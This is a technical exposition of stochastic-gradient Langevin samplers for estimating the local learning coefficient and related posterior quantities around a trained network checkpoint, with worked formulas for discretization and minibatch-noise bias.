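# Stochastic-gradient MCMC samplers for the posterior around a trained network checkpoint

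## The posterior around a trained checkpoint and what is measured from it

Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SGMCMC) algorithms sample a model's parameters from a chosen probability distribution, using only a small part of the data at each step. Researchers first developed them for Bayesian statistics on large datasets. More recently, some have applied them to fully or partly trained neural networks, sampling parameters near the values that training produced and recording how much worse the predictions become.

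A neural network computes an output from an input using its parameters, a vector w of d numbers. The loss L_n(w) is the network's average error over n training examples. For a language model, this is the average of −log p(x_i|w), where p is the probability the network gives to the word or word-piece that actually came next. Training lowers the loss by stepping against its gradient, the vector of its d partial derivatives. Computing the exact gradient requires all n examples, so training programs estimate it from a minibatch, a small random sample of m examples. From time to time they save the current parameters as a checkpoint, written w*.

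Two checkpoints can have the same loss even though almost any small parameter change worsens the predictions of one, while changes in many directions leave the other's predictions just as good. The loss at w* doesn't distinguish these cases, and its second derivatives do so only partly. Drawing random parameter values from the posterior around w* explores the nearby networks directly.

### The localized posterior

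Bayesian statistics starts from a prior distribution over parameters and multiplies it by the probability of the observed data. The product, rescaled so that it integrates to one, is the posterior. For n independent examples the probability of the data is exp(−nL_n(w)), so low loss means high posterior density. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, a paper that appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025, altered this recipe in two places. They multiplied the loss term by a factor β, and for the prior they took a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint. The result is the localized posterior:

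p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

The factor nβ, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the distribution concentrates on parameters with low loss. Ignoring the second term, an increase in loss of 1/(nβ) divides the density by e, about 2.7. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, which Lau and colleagues used for their larger test networks, nβ is about 72,000, so a loss increase of 0.000014 is enough to divide the density by e.

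The tether strength γ sets how strongly distance from the checkpoint w* is penalized. In a direction where the loss is flat, only the tether acts, and the draws follow a normal distribution around w* with standard deviation 1/√γ, the tether radius. This radius is per parameter, so with d free parameters the typical distance from the checkpoint is √(d/γ), which can be very large in a large network even when the radius is small.

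Nobody can compute averages under this distribution exactly for a real network, because the normalizing constant is an integral over all d parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) approximates them by averaging over a sequence of parameter settings. Each setting is a random modification of the one before, made under a rule that ensures the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability in the long run. The rule needs only ratios of the density or gradients of its logarithm, neither of which depends on the normalizing constant. In the simplest SGMCMC sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), each modification is a minibatch gradient step plus Gaussian noise scaled to match the step size.

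### Volume near a minimum

Most of this work estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Let w* be a minimum of the population loss L(w), the average loss over unlimited data, and let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters near w* whose loss is within ε of L(w*). The LLC is the exponent with which V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

When the loss is quadratic with positive curvature μ_i along each direction i, the region is an ellipsoid with half-width √(2ε/μ_i) along that direction. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, and each direction contributes one half regardless of its curvature. A direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power has a half-width proportional to ε^(1/4) and contributes one quarter. A flat direction contributes nothing.

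Degenerate minima, which have directions of zero curvature, need not split up so neatly. For example, every second derivative of the two-parameter loss u²v² vanishes at the origin, but the origin is not surrounded by equally good parameters, since the loss is zero only on the two axes. Within the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, the region u²v² < ε is a cross with thinning arms and area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is therefore ½, compared with d/2 = 1 for a non-degenerate minimum in two dimensions, and there is an extra logarithmic factor. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) states the general theorem that, for any non-negative analytic function, meaning one that equals a convergent power series near each point, the volume behaves as c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1), where λ is a rational number and m is a whole number called the multiplicity.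 For u²v², the multiplicity is 2.

### From an average loss to the LLC

Measuring a volume in a million dimensions is hopeless, but the average loss of the draws carries the same exponent. Write K for the excess loss L(w) − L(w*). If the volume below level K grows as K^λ, then the amount of parameter space at level K is proportional to K^(λ−1), and the posterior weights it by exp(−nβK). The excess loss then follows a gamma distribution, whose mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ leaves λ. This is the reasoning behind the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

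λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

Here E is the average over the localized posterior. If a chain at nβ = 72,000 has an average loss 0.001 above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 72.

The short derivation uses the population loss L, but a sampler only has the empirical loss L_n, whose random deviations from L matter most where L is nearly flat. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) shows that nβ times the average excess loss equals λ, plus √(λβ/2) times a random variable with mean zero, plus smaller terms. A small β therefore reduces the noise from the finite dataset, but nβ must still grow with n, or the draws will not concentrate near the minimum. Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n meets both conditions. He also chose it because he wanted to estimate the Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the total probability that the model gives the data, and at that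 temperature the average of nL_n agrees with it to leading order. Convergence can be slow, because the random term in general falls only as 1/√(log n). If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, then for λ = 100 and a million examples the standard deviation of that term is at most about 1.9. In some models, including all non-degenerate ones, the term vanishes.

The practical estimator does not meet all the conditions of his theorem. The parameters must lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set whose boundary is given by analytic functions. The log-ratio between the best model's probabilities and any other's must be analytic in w, and its mean must be at least a fixed multiple of its mean square. For a local version, w* must be a lowest point of its neighbourhood and at least as degenerate as any equally good point there. The Gaussian tether violates the compactness condition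 because it gives some probability to every point of the d-dimensional space. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) say in *From Global to Local* that the theorem therefore does not cover their experiments. Lau and colleagues argue that the proof carries over with some coefficient in place of λ. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave to future work. They also say it is unclear whether the mean-square condition holds for real data.

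The estimator also departs from the theorem by subtracting the loss of a checkpoint fitted to the sample, rather than the loss of the best parameter for unlimited data. Watanabe warned against this substitution in degenerate models. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they use the data twice, but report no ill effect in linear networks whose coefficients are known. None of this shows that the estimator fails, but confidence in it rests more on experiments than on proof, and Urdshals and colleagues note that nobody knows the true LLC for large transformers.

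### A soft count that depends on the tether

For a quadratic loss the average has an exact formula, and it is the best guide to what a sampler ought to return. Let L_n(w) − L_n(w*) = ½ Σ μ_i u_i², with u_i the displacement along the i-th principal direction. The exponent of the localized posterior becomes −½ Σ (nβμ_i + γ) u_i², so the u_i are independent normal variables with variances 1/(nβμ_i + γ). The mean excess loss is ½ Σ μ_i/(nβμ_i + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives

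λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ)

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identify this sum as half the effective number of well-determined parameters, a quantity David MacKay introduced in 1992. A direction contributes nearly ½ when its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), exactly ¼ when its curvature equals γ/(nβ), and almost nothing when its curvature is far below.

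Take three directions with curvatures 1, 0.001 and 0. Two of them constrain the parameters, so the LLC is 1. With nβ = 1,000, which under Watanabe's rule corresponds to about nine thousand examples, the formula gives:

| Tether strength γ | μ = 1 | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 0.455 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.460 |

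Every row uses the same network and exact averages, so neither the network nor sampling error explains the differences. The estimate depends on nβ and γ only through the ratio nβ/γ, so dividing γ by a hundred has the same effect as multiplying nβ by a hundred. If the tether is strong enough to dominate every direction, the estimate reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, which is no longer a count.

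Even the ranking of two checkpoints can depend on nβ/γ. A minimum with two directions of curvature 1 scores higher than a minimum with three directions of curvature 0.001 when nβ/γ is 1,000 (1.0 against 0.75), but lower when the ratio is 100,000 (1.0 against 1.49). The soft count also depends on the choice of units, because stretching one parameter changes its curvature relative to γ, whereas the LLC stays the same under any smooth invertible change of coordinates.

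Ji and colleagues found no clean gap between stiff and flat directions in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They computed curvature spectra on a bracket-matching task for all 144 of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and evaluated the formula without drawing any samples. Without a gap to make the count plateau, it grew roughly as the 0.6 power of nβ/γ, increasing about sixteenfold as the ratio rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶. An LLC estimate for such a model therefore means little without the values of nβ and γ used to obtain it.

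The quadratic formula is also inaccurate at degenerate minima. For u²v², every μ_i is zero and the formula returns 0. The exact average at nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1 is 0.39, because the draws spread out along the arms of the cross, where there is curvature that is absent at the origin. Sampling captures this difference, which justifies using it instead of computing second derivatives. The exact average approaches the true value of ½ slowly, and is still only about 0.45 at γ = 0.01.

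All of this assumes that w* is a minimum, but checkpoints from the middle of training usually are not. Ji and colleagues give the one-dimensional example L(u) = ½(u − b)², with the tether at u = 0 and the true minimum at b. For nβ = 72,000, γ = 1 and b = 0.01, their formula gives an estimate of about −3.1. The draws are correct, but they gather around a point with lower loss than the checkpoint, so the subtraction gives a negative number. A negative estimate therefore does not prove that the sampler is broken. Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a stronger tether as remedies, but warn that too strong a tether overwhelms the influence of the loss.

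### Single components and other averages

Researchers often want to measure one part of a network, such as a single attention head. They split the parameter space into a product U × C, where C contains the parameters of that part, then hold the parameters in U at their checkpoint values and sample over C. The tether acts only on the parameters in C, but the loss is still computed using the whole network.

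The coefficient of such a slice can differ from that of the whole, as small examples from Ji and colleagues show. With (u + v)², each parameter alone has coefficient ½, and so does the pair, because both change the same output. With u²v², each parameter alone has coefficient 0, since the loss is zero along either axis, while the pair has ½. The loss (y + x²)² has coefficient ½, but freezing y at 0 leaves x⁴, with coefficient ¼. Ji and colleagues also prove that for a quadratic loss the joint estimate never exceeds the sum of the separate ones. For the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, the joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum. The inequality fails for u²v², so it cannot serve as a general check on a sampler.

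The same draws can be used to estimate other posterior averages. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a susceptibility as the rate at which a posterior average changes when the data distribution shifts slightly. If the shift adds hΔ(w) to the loss, with h small, the derivative of the average of a quantity φ with respect to h at h = 0 is −nβ times the covariance of φ and Δ under the original posterior. This covariance can be estimated by recording both quantities along the chain, without retraining or resampling. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses a version in which the shift is towards a single token in a single context. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a negative value means that the component being studied favours that token in that context.

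Bayesian influence functions trace a network's behaviour back to individual training examples. Hitchcock and Hoogland list them among the local quantities that need these samplers. The derivation is the same, except that the weight of one training example is perturbed, and the result is again a covariance, this time between that example's loss and the behaviour of interest.

These covariances are less informative if the draws do not respond to the loss. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) replaced the localized posterior with a Gaussian of equal width in all directions and recomputed the susceptibilities of the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M. A single principal component then explained 87% of the variance instead of 71%, and their clustering algorithm found 288 groups of tokens instead of 510. A chain influenced only by the tether would therefore still return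 plausible-looking numbers, but much of the distinction between components would be lost.

### Local and global sampling

Most of the literature on SGMCMC for neural networks is about Bayesian prediction, which averages the outputs of many networks, weighted by the full posterior. The usual worry there is whether a chain visits enough of the separate minima, so a chain does well if it leaves w* for a deeper minimum and fails if it never leaves. For the measurements described here, the chain should instead stay near w* and cover that neighbourhood in the right proportions, including its flat and oddly shaped parts. Some Bayesian ensembles also start from a trained network and sample around it.

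According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, the known guarantees that SGLD converges to its target over the whole space require some limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the origin. They prove that the squared-error loss of a deep linear network, which has N weight matrices and no nonlinearities, is a polynomial of degree 2N in the parameters, and that it violates the required limits when N exceeds 1. Confining the parameters to a compact region might make such proofs work, but the chains people run have no such boundary. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open question which region these chains effectively cover in a finite run.

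## Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics with a tether

SGLD is much like ordinary training, except that it adds random noise to each gradient step and uses all the parameter settings it passes through instead of only the last. The noise must be exactly the right size, which is derived from a continuous-time random process.

### The Langevin diffusion

For a density p(w), the Langevin diffusion is the process

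dW = ½ ∇log p(W) dt + dB

The first term, the drift, moves the parameters steadily towards higher density. The second term is Brownian motion, which over a time t adds independent normal noise to each parameter, with mean zero and variance t.

The case of one parameter shows why this motion samples p. If many particles follow it and their density at some moment is p, the drift carries them past any point u at a rate of ½ p(u) (log p)′(u) = ½ p′(u). The random motion spreads particles from crowded places to emptier ones, at a rate of −½ p′(u). The two flows cancel at every point, so the density stays the same. The same cancellation holds along each coordinate in d dimensions, so p is the stationary distribution. Under fairly mild conditions, the density of the particles approaches p from any starting point.

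The cancellation depends on the balance between drift and noise. With half the noise variance, the particles would settle into a density proportional to p² rather than p. For the localized posterior, squaring the density doubles both nβ and γ, so a program that scales the noise wrongly samples at a different temperature from the one the user chose.

For the localized posterior, ∇log p(w) is −nβ∇L_n(w) − γ(w − w*).

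### The update and the loop

A computer can only follow the diffusion in steps. It evaluates the drift at the current position, holds it fixed for a time ε, and adds normal noise of variance ε. Hitchcock and Hoogland trace this scheme, now known as the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, to a 1981 paper by Parisi. It still needs the gradient over all n examples at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced that gradient with a minibatch estimate. If g is the gradient of the average loss on m random examples and η is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, the update for the localized posterior is

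Δw = −(ε/2) [ nβ g + γ (w − w*) ] + √ε η

The update is a training step with learning rate εnβ/2, plus the tether and the noise. In their deep linear networks of about 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and a million examples. That corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.0007, with noise of standard deviation 0.00014 on each parameter. Across all 100 million parameters, the noise moves the network a distance of about 1.4 at every step.

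The complete procedure for estimating the LLC is short:

```
inputs: checkpoint w*, step size ε, inverse temperature nβ,
        tether strength γ, batch size m, steps T, burn-in B

w ← w*
losses ← empty list
for t = 0, 1, ..., T − 1:
    draw a minibatch of m examples
    loss ← average loss of the minibatch at w     (forward pass)
    g ← gradient of that loss at w                (backward pass)
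    if t ≥ B: append loss to losses               (before w moves)
    η ← d independent standard normal numbers
    w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβ·g + γ·(w − w*)] + √ε·η

baseline ← average loss at w*
return nβ·(mean of losses − baseline)
```

The program records the loss before updating the parameters, using the same minibatch that supplies the gradient. The forward pass has already computed this loss, so recording it requires no extra computation. The loss is also an unbiased estimate of L_n(w), because the minibatch is freshly drawn and the current w depends only on earlier ones. After the update, the loss on the same minibatch would tend to be too low, because w has just moved downhill on that minibatch.

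Implementations differ in small ways. Lau and colleagues shuffle the dataset once and work through it in blocks instead of drawing fresh random minibatches. They compute the baseline on the whole dataset, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland compute it on the chain's first minibatch. Step sizes copied between papers may need converting, because some papers scale the drift by ε and set the noise variance to 2ε, so their ε is half of the one used here.

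### Shrinking steps and constant steps

Welling and Teh decreased ε towards zero during sampling. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the chain can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum. The schedule ε_t = a(b + t)^(−κ) meets both conditions when κ is above 0.5 and at most 1. In their two-parameter demonstration, with 100 data points and a million steps, ε fell from 0.01 to 0.0001.

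Shrinking the step size ε toward zero removes two errors. The first comes from holding the drift fixed during each step, which matters less as the steps get shorter. The second comes from noise in the minibatch gradient. The variance this noise adds per step is proportional to ε², while that of the injected noise is proportional to ε, so the injected noise eventually dominates. Welling and Teh argue informally that the draws then approach the exact posterior.

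Shrinking ε slows the chain down. A step of size ε advances the diffusion by a time ε, and with κ = 0.55 the total time after T steps grows only as T^0.45, so doubling that time takes almost five times as many steps. Late draws are also nearly identical, which is why Welling and Teh weight each draw by its step size when they average. They also mention that one can instead stop shrinking ε once the remaining error is negligible.

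Current practice is to use one small ε throughout. Lau and colleagues do this, as do Hitchcock and Hoogland, and the examples for the *DevInterp* library on PyPI set a single learning rate of 0.001 for chains of 200 draws. A small constant ε suits local sampling because Welling and Teh used large early steps to find a region of high probability, whereas a chain that starts at a trained checkpoint is already in the region of interest and could leave it if the steps were large. The drawback is that a chain with constant ε converges to a slightly wrong distribution, and running it longer does not remove this error.

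### How wrong a constant step is

With exact gradients and a quadratic loss, the error has a closed form. Take one direction with loss curvature μ, and write a = nβμ + γ for its total curvature, including the tether. The correct variance of the draws is 1/a. The update for the displacement u is

u′ = (1 − εa/2) u + √ε η

In the stationary distribution, u′ and u have the same variance v, so v = (1 − εa/2)² v + ε. Solving for v gives

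v = 1 / [ a (1 − εa/4) ]

The draws therefore spread too widely, by an amount that depends only on the product εa. The excess loss is proportional to the variance, so this direction's contribution to the LLC estimate is too large by the same factor. For a stiff direction, which should contribute ½:

| εa | Factor on u at each step | Variance, relative to the correct value | Contribution to the LLC |
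|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.667 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 4 | 2 |

At εa = 3, each step before noise takes the chain across the minimum to half its previous distance on the other side. The chain is stable, but its stationary variance is four times the correct value. At εa = 4, the factor multiplying the distance from the minimum reaches −1, and the chain has no stationary distribution. Above 4, each step before noise lands farther from the minimum than where it started.

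For small steps, the overestimate summed over all directions is approximately (εnβ/8) Σ μ_i. This complicates comparisons between checkpoints, because the LLC is supposed to be a count that does not depend on the size of the curvatures, but the bias is proportional to their sum. If training makes a network's minimum sharper without changing the number of constrained directions, estimates at a fixed ε will still drift upwards.

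A very small ε makes the chain slow to spread out. A chain starting at the checkpoint has zero variance, and each step multiplies the shortfall in variance by (1 − εa/2)². At εa = 0.1 the variance comes within 5% of its final value after about 30 steps, but every direction has to use the same ε. In the earlier example of three directions with curvatures 1, 0.001 and 0, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the total curvatures are 1,001, 2 and 1, and the exact average is 0.750. A step size of 0.001 gives 0.916, and the chain takes about 1,500 steps to spread out in the second direction. A step size of 0.0001 gives 0.762, but the chain takes 15,000 steps to spread out in that direction. At 0.005 the chain is unstable in the first direction and diverges.

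Steps that are too large raise the estimate, and chains that are too short lower it. For a fixed number of steps, the two errors can cancel, so an estimate that matches a known answer doesn't by itself show that the draws are right.

### Why no one corrects the steps

There is a standard cure for discretization bias. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm treats each step from w to w′ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

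min( 1, p(w′) q(w|w′) / [ p(w) q(w′|w) ] )

where q(w′|w) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w. If the test fails, the chain stays where it is and counts w again. This makes p exactly stationary, whatever the step size.

The ratio contains nβ times the difference in loss between the two points, which requires a pass over the entire dataset. With a million examples and minibatches of 500, that pass multiplies the work per step by 2,000. Estimating the difference from the minibatch avoids the full pass but is too noisy. Suppose the changes in individual examples' losses have a standard deviation of just 0.001. The average over 500 of them, multiplied by an nβ of 72,000, is then off by about 3.2, so the ratio is wrong by a factor of about 25. Lau and colleagues say such tests are possible but typically either ineffective or inefficient.

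High dimension also slows the corrected sampler, though this is a smaller problem. Roberts and Rosenthal (1998), in *Optimal scaling of discrete approximations to Langevin diffusions*, show that the sampler is most efficient when it accepts 57.4% of proposals, and that the number of steps it needs grows as the cube root of the dimension. In the quadratic case, the logarithm of the acceptance ratio is the sum over directions of (εa²/8)(u² − u′²), so small errors from every direction add up in a single decision. With a million directions and εa = 0.1, the test would accept fewer than one proposal in ten thousand, and reaching 57.4% would require steps three to four times smaller. Yet uncorrected steps of the original size overestimate the LLC by only 2.6%. The test rejects moves based on the total error in the whole parameter vector, which is much stricter than an average loss requires.

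*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared the two samplers on a network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons. The data were generated from the network itself, so the true parameters were known, and the dataset ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD with minibatches of 32 gave estimates similar to those of the corrected full-gradient sampler at every size, and its computational advantage grew with the dataset. This is good evidence that minibatches and the missing correction introduced little error in that network at the step size used, 10⁻⁵. It is weaker evidence that the estimates were right, because both samplers used the same step size and started from the same parameters, so chains that had not yet spread out could agree on too low a value.

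The acceptance probability is still useful as a warning. Lau and colleagues recommend computing it on about one step in twenty, without rejecting any steps, and tuning ε until it averages between 0.9 and 0.95. The step size should be reduced if the average is below that range and can be increased if it is above, but their printed instructions reverse these directions. Their formula for q assumes drift ε and noise variance 2ε, so it needs converting before use with the update above.

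### Losses steeper than a quadratic

The limit εa < 4 assumes that curvature is the same everywhere, but on a quartic loss curvature grows with distance from the minimum. If nβL(u) = u⁴/2 and there is no tether, the Langevin diffusion is dX = −X³dt + dB. In continuous time the steeper gradient is harmless because it only pushes X back toward the minimum harder. The discretized chain moves from u to u − εu³, plus noise, and once εu² exceeds 2 the drift overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. With ε = 0.01 and no noise, a chain at u = 20 goes to −60, then to 2,100, then to about −93 million.

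No fixed step size rules this out, because normally distributed noise can move the chain any distance. In 1996, Roberts and Tweedie described the problem for a class of polynomial log-densities. *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* (Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, 2009) cites a 2002 proof by Mattingly, Stuart and Higham that, for this exact quartic example, the mean square of u tends to infinity as the chain runs at any fixed step size. The 2009 paper's own theorem covers a fixed time interval as the step size shrinks to zero. Individual paths then converge to the true diffusion, but the mean of |u| still diverges because extremely rare paths reach extremely large values.

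These results are less serious in practice than they sound. At ε = 0.01 the overshoot begins at |u| = 14, but the target distribution has a standard deviation of 0.69 and its density at 14 is e^(−20,000) times its peak, so a chain of ordinary length will never get there. The theorem of Hutzenthaler and colleagues also concerns one-dimensional equations and requires growth like |u|^p with p > 1, so it doesn't cover a drift such as u log|u|. Hitchcock and Hoogland's summary, that any growth faster than linear makes the algorithm diverge, is therefore a little too broad. Their polynomial losses for deep linear networks do grow fast enough to meet the growth condition, but the theorem can't be used to predict how long a chain near a checkpoint will run before it diverges.

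The more immediate danger is that curvature rises sharply within the region the chain is meant to explore, which measuring it at the checkpoint would not reveal. At the centre of the earlier example u²v², where only the tether supplies curvature, the quadratic rule with γ = 1 would permit any ε below 4. Along the arm v = 0, the curvature in the v direction is 2u². With nβ = 1,000, the limit at u = 1 is about 0.002, two thousand times smaller than at the centre.

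With ε = 0.001, the arm becomes unstable beyond |u| = 1.41, which a chain with a tether radius of 1 can easily reach. Ignoring noise and the tiny pull of the tether, each step multiplies v by 1 − u² and u by 1 − v². From u = 1.6 and v = 0.1, v grows and changes sign at each step, and the loss rises from 0.026 to 0.23 in four steps. By then v is large enough to pull u back towards the centre, which ends the instability, and two steps later the loss is about 0.005. From u = 2.5, the parameters diverge instead, and both exceed a hundred million in magnitude after five steps. Since the noise moves u by only about 0.03 per step, a chain will usually become unstable and recover before u gets large enough for the parameters to diverge.

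Even the spike that recovers on its own distorts the LLC estimate. Its seven recorded losses sum to 0.77, so one such spike among a thousand draws adds 0.77 to the estimate, when the exact value is 0.39. The tether cannot prevent this, because it pulls in the same direction as the loss gradient and slightly lengthens the overshoot.

### What the loss trace shows

The loss trace, the sequence of recorded minibatch losses, is the first thing to check. In a healthy chain started at a minimum, the loss rises from its value at the checkpoint as the draws spread out, then levels off and fluctuates from minibatch to minibatch. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope after it levels off can mean a serious underestimate. For their deep linear networks, they discarded the first 90% of every chain.

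Instability shows up in the trace as isolated spikes that fall back, or as a rise that continues until the values become infinite or NaN (the result of undefined arithmetic such as infinity minus infinity). Hitchcock and Hoogland saw spikes when they ran SGLD on an attention head of a small language model. Moderate discretization bias is harder to catch because the trace still levels off. At εa = 3, it quickly settles into a steady plateau, but at the wrong height. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that SGLD with too large a step can return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious sign of trouble.

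Repeating the run may not expose the error either. Hutzenthaler and colleagues simulated an equation with cubic drift whose exact solution is known, ten times at each of several noise levels, averaging 100,000 paths each time. At one level, all ten estimates of the mean square were between 0.66 and 0.74, but the true value was 1.24. At the next level, five of the ten simulations ended in NaN and the other five gave about 0.5, a third of the true value of 1.54. The noise in that equation grows with the displacement, unlike in SGLD, so the size and direction of the error don't carry over. But the example shows that simulations can agree closely and still be wrong, and that finishing without NaN doesn't make an estimate reliable. Lau and colleagues removed diverged chains by hand from their image-model experiments and report that such chains were too rare to change the curves.

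Some sampling schemes tolerate steep losses, for instance by limiting the drift or by adapting the step size to the position. None of the five samplers in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark limits the drift. Users mostly search for a safe step size instead. An earlier version of the DevInterp library, described in Timaeus' *devinterp package*, includes a tool that runs the estimator over a grid of temperatures and step sizes, by default eight step sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². According to the quadratic formula, the bias is proportional to ε for small steps, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps should lower the estimate by half of its bias. If the estimate barely changes, discretization is probably not the main source of error.

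## How minibatch noise biases the draws and the recorded losses

Halving the step size also tests for a second error, which comes from gradient noise, the random error of the minibatch gradient. The formulas so far left it out by assuming exact gradients. Gradient noise changes where the chain goes and therefore which distribution it samples. Evaluation noise, the random error of the minibatch loss at a fixed parameter setting, changes only the recorded loss. More draws can average out evaluation noise in the mean loss, but they don't remove the bias from gradient noise or discretization.

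### How far gradient noise spreads the draws

Take one direction of a quadratic loss, with total curvature a = nβμ + γ as before. Suppose the gradients of individual examples along that direction have variance σ². The average over m independently drawn examples then has variance σ²/m. The update multiplies the gradient by εnβ/2, so each step adds a random displacement of variance ε²(nβ)²σ²/(4m) to the injected noise of variance ε. The total is ε(1 + κ), where

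κ = ε (nβ)² σ² / (4m)

The equation for the stationary variance becomes v = (1 − εa/2)² v + ε(1 + κ), and its solution is

v = (1 + κ) / [ a (1 − εa/4) ]

Gradient noise therefore inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + κ, on top of the discretization bias. The inverse temperature enters as a square because it amplifies the gradient's errors but leaves the injected noise alone. (If the program draws each minibatch without replacement, κ shrinks by a further factor of (n − m)/(n − 1), which hardly matters for small batches.)

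In the earlier case of a million examples, nβ is about 72,400. If σ² is 10⁻⁴, so that individual gradients typically differ by about 0.01, and ε is also 10⁻⁴, then κ is 13.1/m. Minibatches of 500 add about 3% to the variance, and minibatches of 8 add about 160%. A stiff direction that should contribute ½ to the LLC estimate contributes 0.51 with minibatches of 500 and 1.32 with minibatches of 8.

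The total overestimate across the constrained directions is roughly ε(nβ)²/(8m) times the sum of the gradient variances in those directions. That sum changes during training. If the gradients of different examples become more alike, the estimated LLC will fall even if the shape of the minimum stays the same.

The formula also helps to interpret Furman and Lau's finding that SGLD with minibatches of 32 agreed closely with a corrected full-gradient sampler. At their largest dataset, 100,000 examples, nβ was about 8,700 and κ was about 5.9σ². A gradient variance σ² of 10⁻⁴ would have widened the draws by 0.06%, and even 0.01 by only 6%. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about chains with a larger ε or nβ.

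### Why the error is not a change of temperature

If κ were the same in every direction, the draws would follow a localized posterior with nβ and γ both divided by 1 + κ, and the user could relabel the results with the temperature the chain actually sampled at. But gradients are generally noisier in some directions than in others.

One important case has a simple answer. When a model trained on log loss matches the true data distribution, the variance of the per-example gradients in any direction equals the curvature of the population loss in that direction. Trained networks satisfy this only approximately, but it gives an idea of the pattern. Putting σ² = μ into the formula, and ignoring the tether and the discretization bias, gives

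v = 1/(nβμ) + εnβ/(4m)

Gradient noise adds the same variance in every direction, which makes little difference where the posterior is wide but can exceed the posterior's own variance where it is narrow. With the settings above and minibatches of 500, the added variance is 0.0036. That is under 3% of the correct variance (0.138) in a direction with curvature 0.0001, but about 260% of the correct variance (0.00138) in a direction with curvature 0.01. No single temperature reproduces both of the resulting variances. The two directions should each contribute ½ to the LLC, but they contribute 0.51 and 1.81.

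In this case κ is nβ/m, or about 145, times the discretization bias. In the stiffer of the two directions, εa is only 0.07, which looks safe by the standards of the previous section and would cause a bias of less than 2% with exact gradients. A step size tuned on full gradients can therefore be far too large for minibatches.

Gradient noise can also be correlated between directions of different curvature, which makes the chain tend to go round certain loops more often one way than the other. An exact Langevin diffusion in equilibrium is reversible, meaning that its statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) measured the asymmetry in SGLD by its entropy production rate, which is zero for a reversible process. The rate fell as the minibatches grew and became negligible once they were large enough. The paper proposes using the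 rate to choose a batch size. However, a negligible rate doesn't show that the draws are accurate, because equal noise in all directions leaves a small-step chain reversible but still makes its draws too wide.

### Constant steps on growing datasets

The inflation factor is a tempered version of a result in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, 2015). The paper derives the exact stationary distribution for a Gaussian model with one unknown mean. There, the average of the draws is correct at any stable step size, and only their spread is wrong. For more general smooth posteriors, the paper shows that the long-run error of an average is proportional to ε to leading order, and that minibatches add a term proportional to the variance of the gradient estimate. At β = 1 and a fixed batch size, that variance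 grows as n².

They also show that after K steps the mean squared error is at most a constant times ε² + 1/(Kε), where the first term comes from bias and the second from the limited number of effectively independent draws. The best ε for a given K shrinks as K^(−1/3), and so does the root mean squared error. Halving that error takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times for an unbiased sampler. These proofs don't cover deep linear networks, so the rates are only a guide for neural networks.

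Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied SGLD as the dataset grows and ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which they describe as standard practice. With β = 1, this keeps the learning rate εn/2 fixed. The posterior gets narrower, but κ grows in proportion to n, and the spread of the SGLD draws levels off. Assuming a strongly convex loss, they prove that the distribution SGLD samples approaches that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is ordinary training without injected noise. With exact gradients and the same step size, the sampled distribution approaches the posterior instead.

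They simulated this with a two-parameter logistic regression on datasets of n = 100 to 100,000 examples. As n grew, the average of the full-gradient draws approached the best parameters at a rate of 1/n, while the averages for SGLD and SGD leveled off at a constant distance from them. The model is tiny and convex, but the mechanism requires only a large κ, which a large network can also have.

A chain started at a checkpoint could go wrong in the same way. Its loss trace would still level off, but the plateau would reflect the random fluctuations of ordinary training more than the posterior. One can check for this directly by multiplying the standard deviation of each parameter's minibatch gradient by εnβ/2 and dividing the result by √ε, the standard deviation of the injected noise. The square of this ratio is κ for that parameter.

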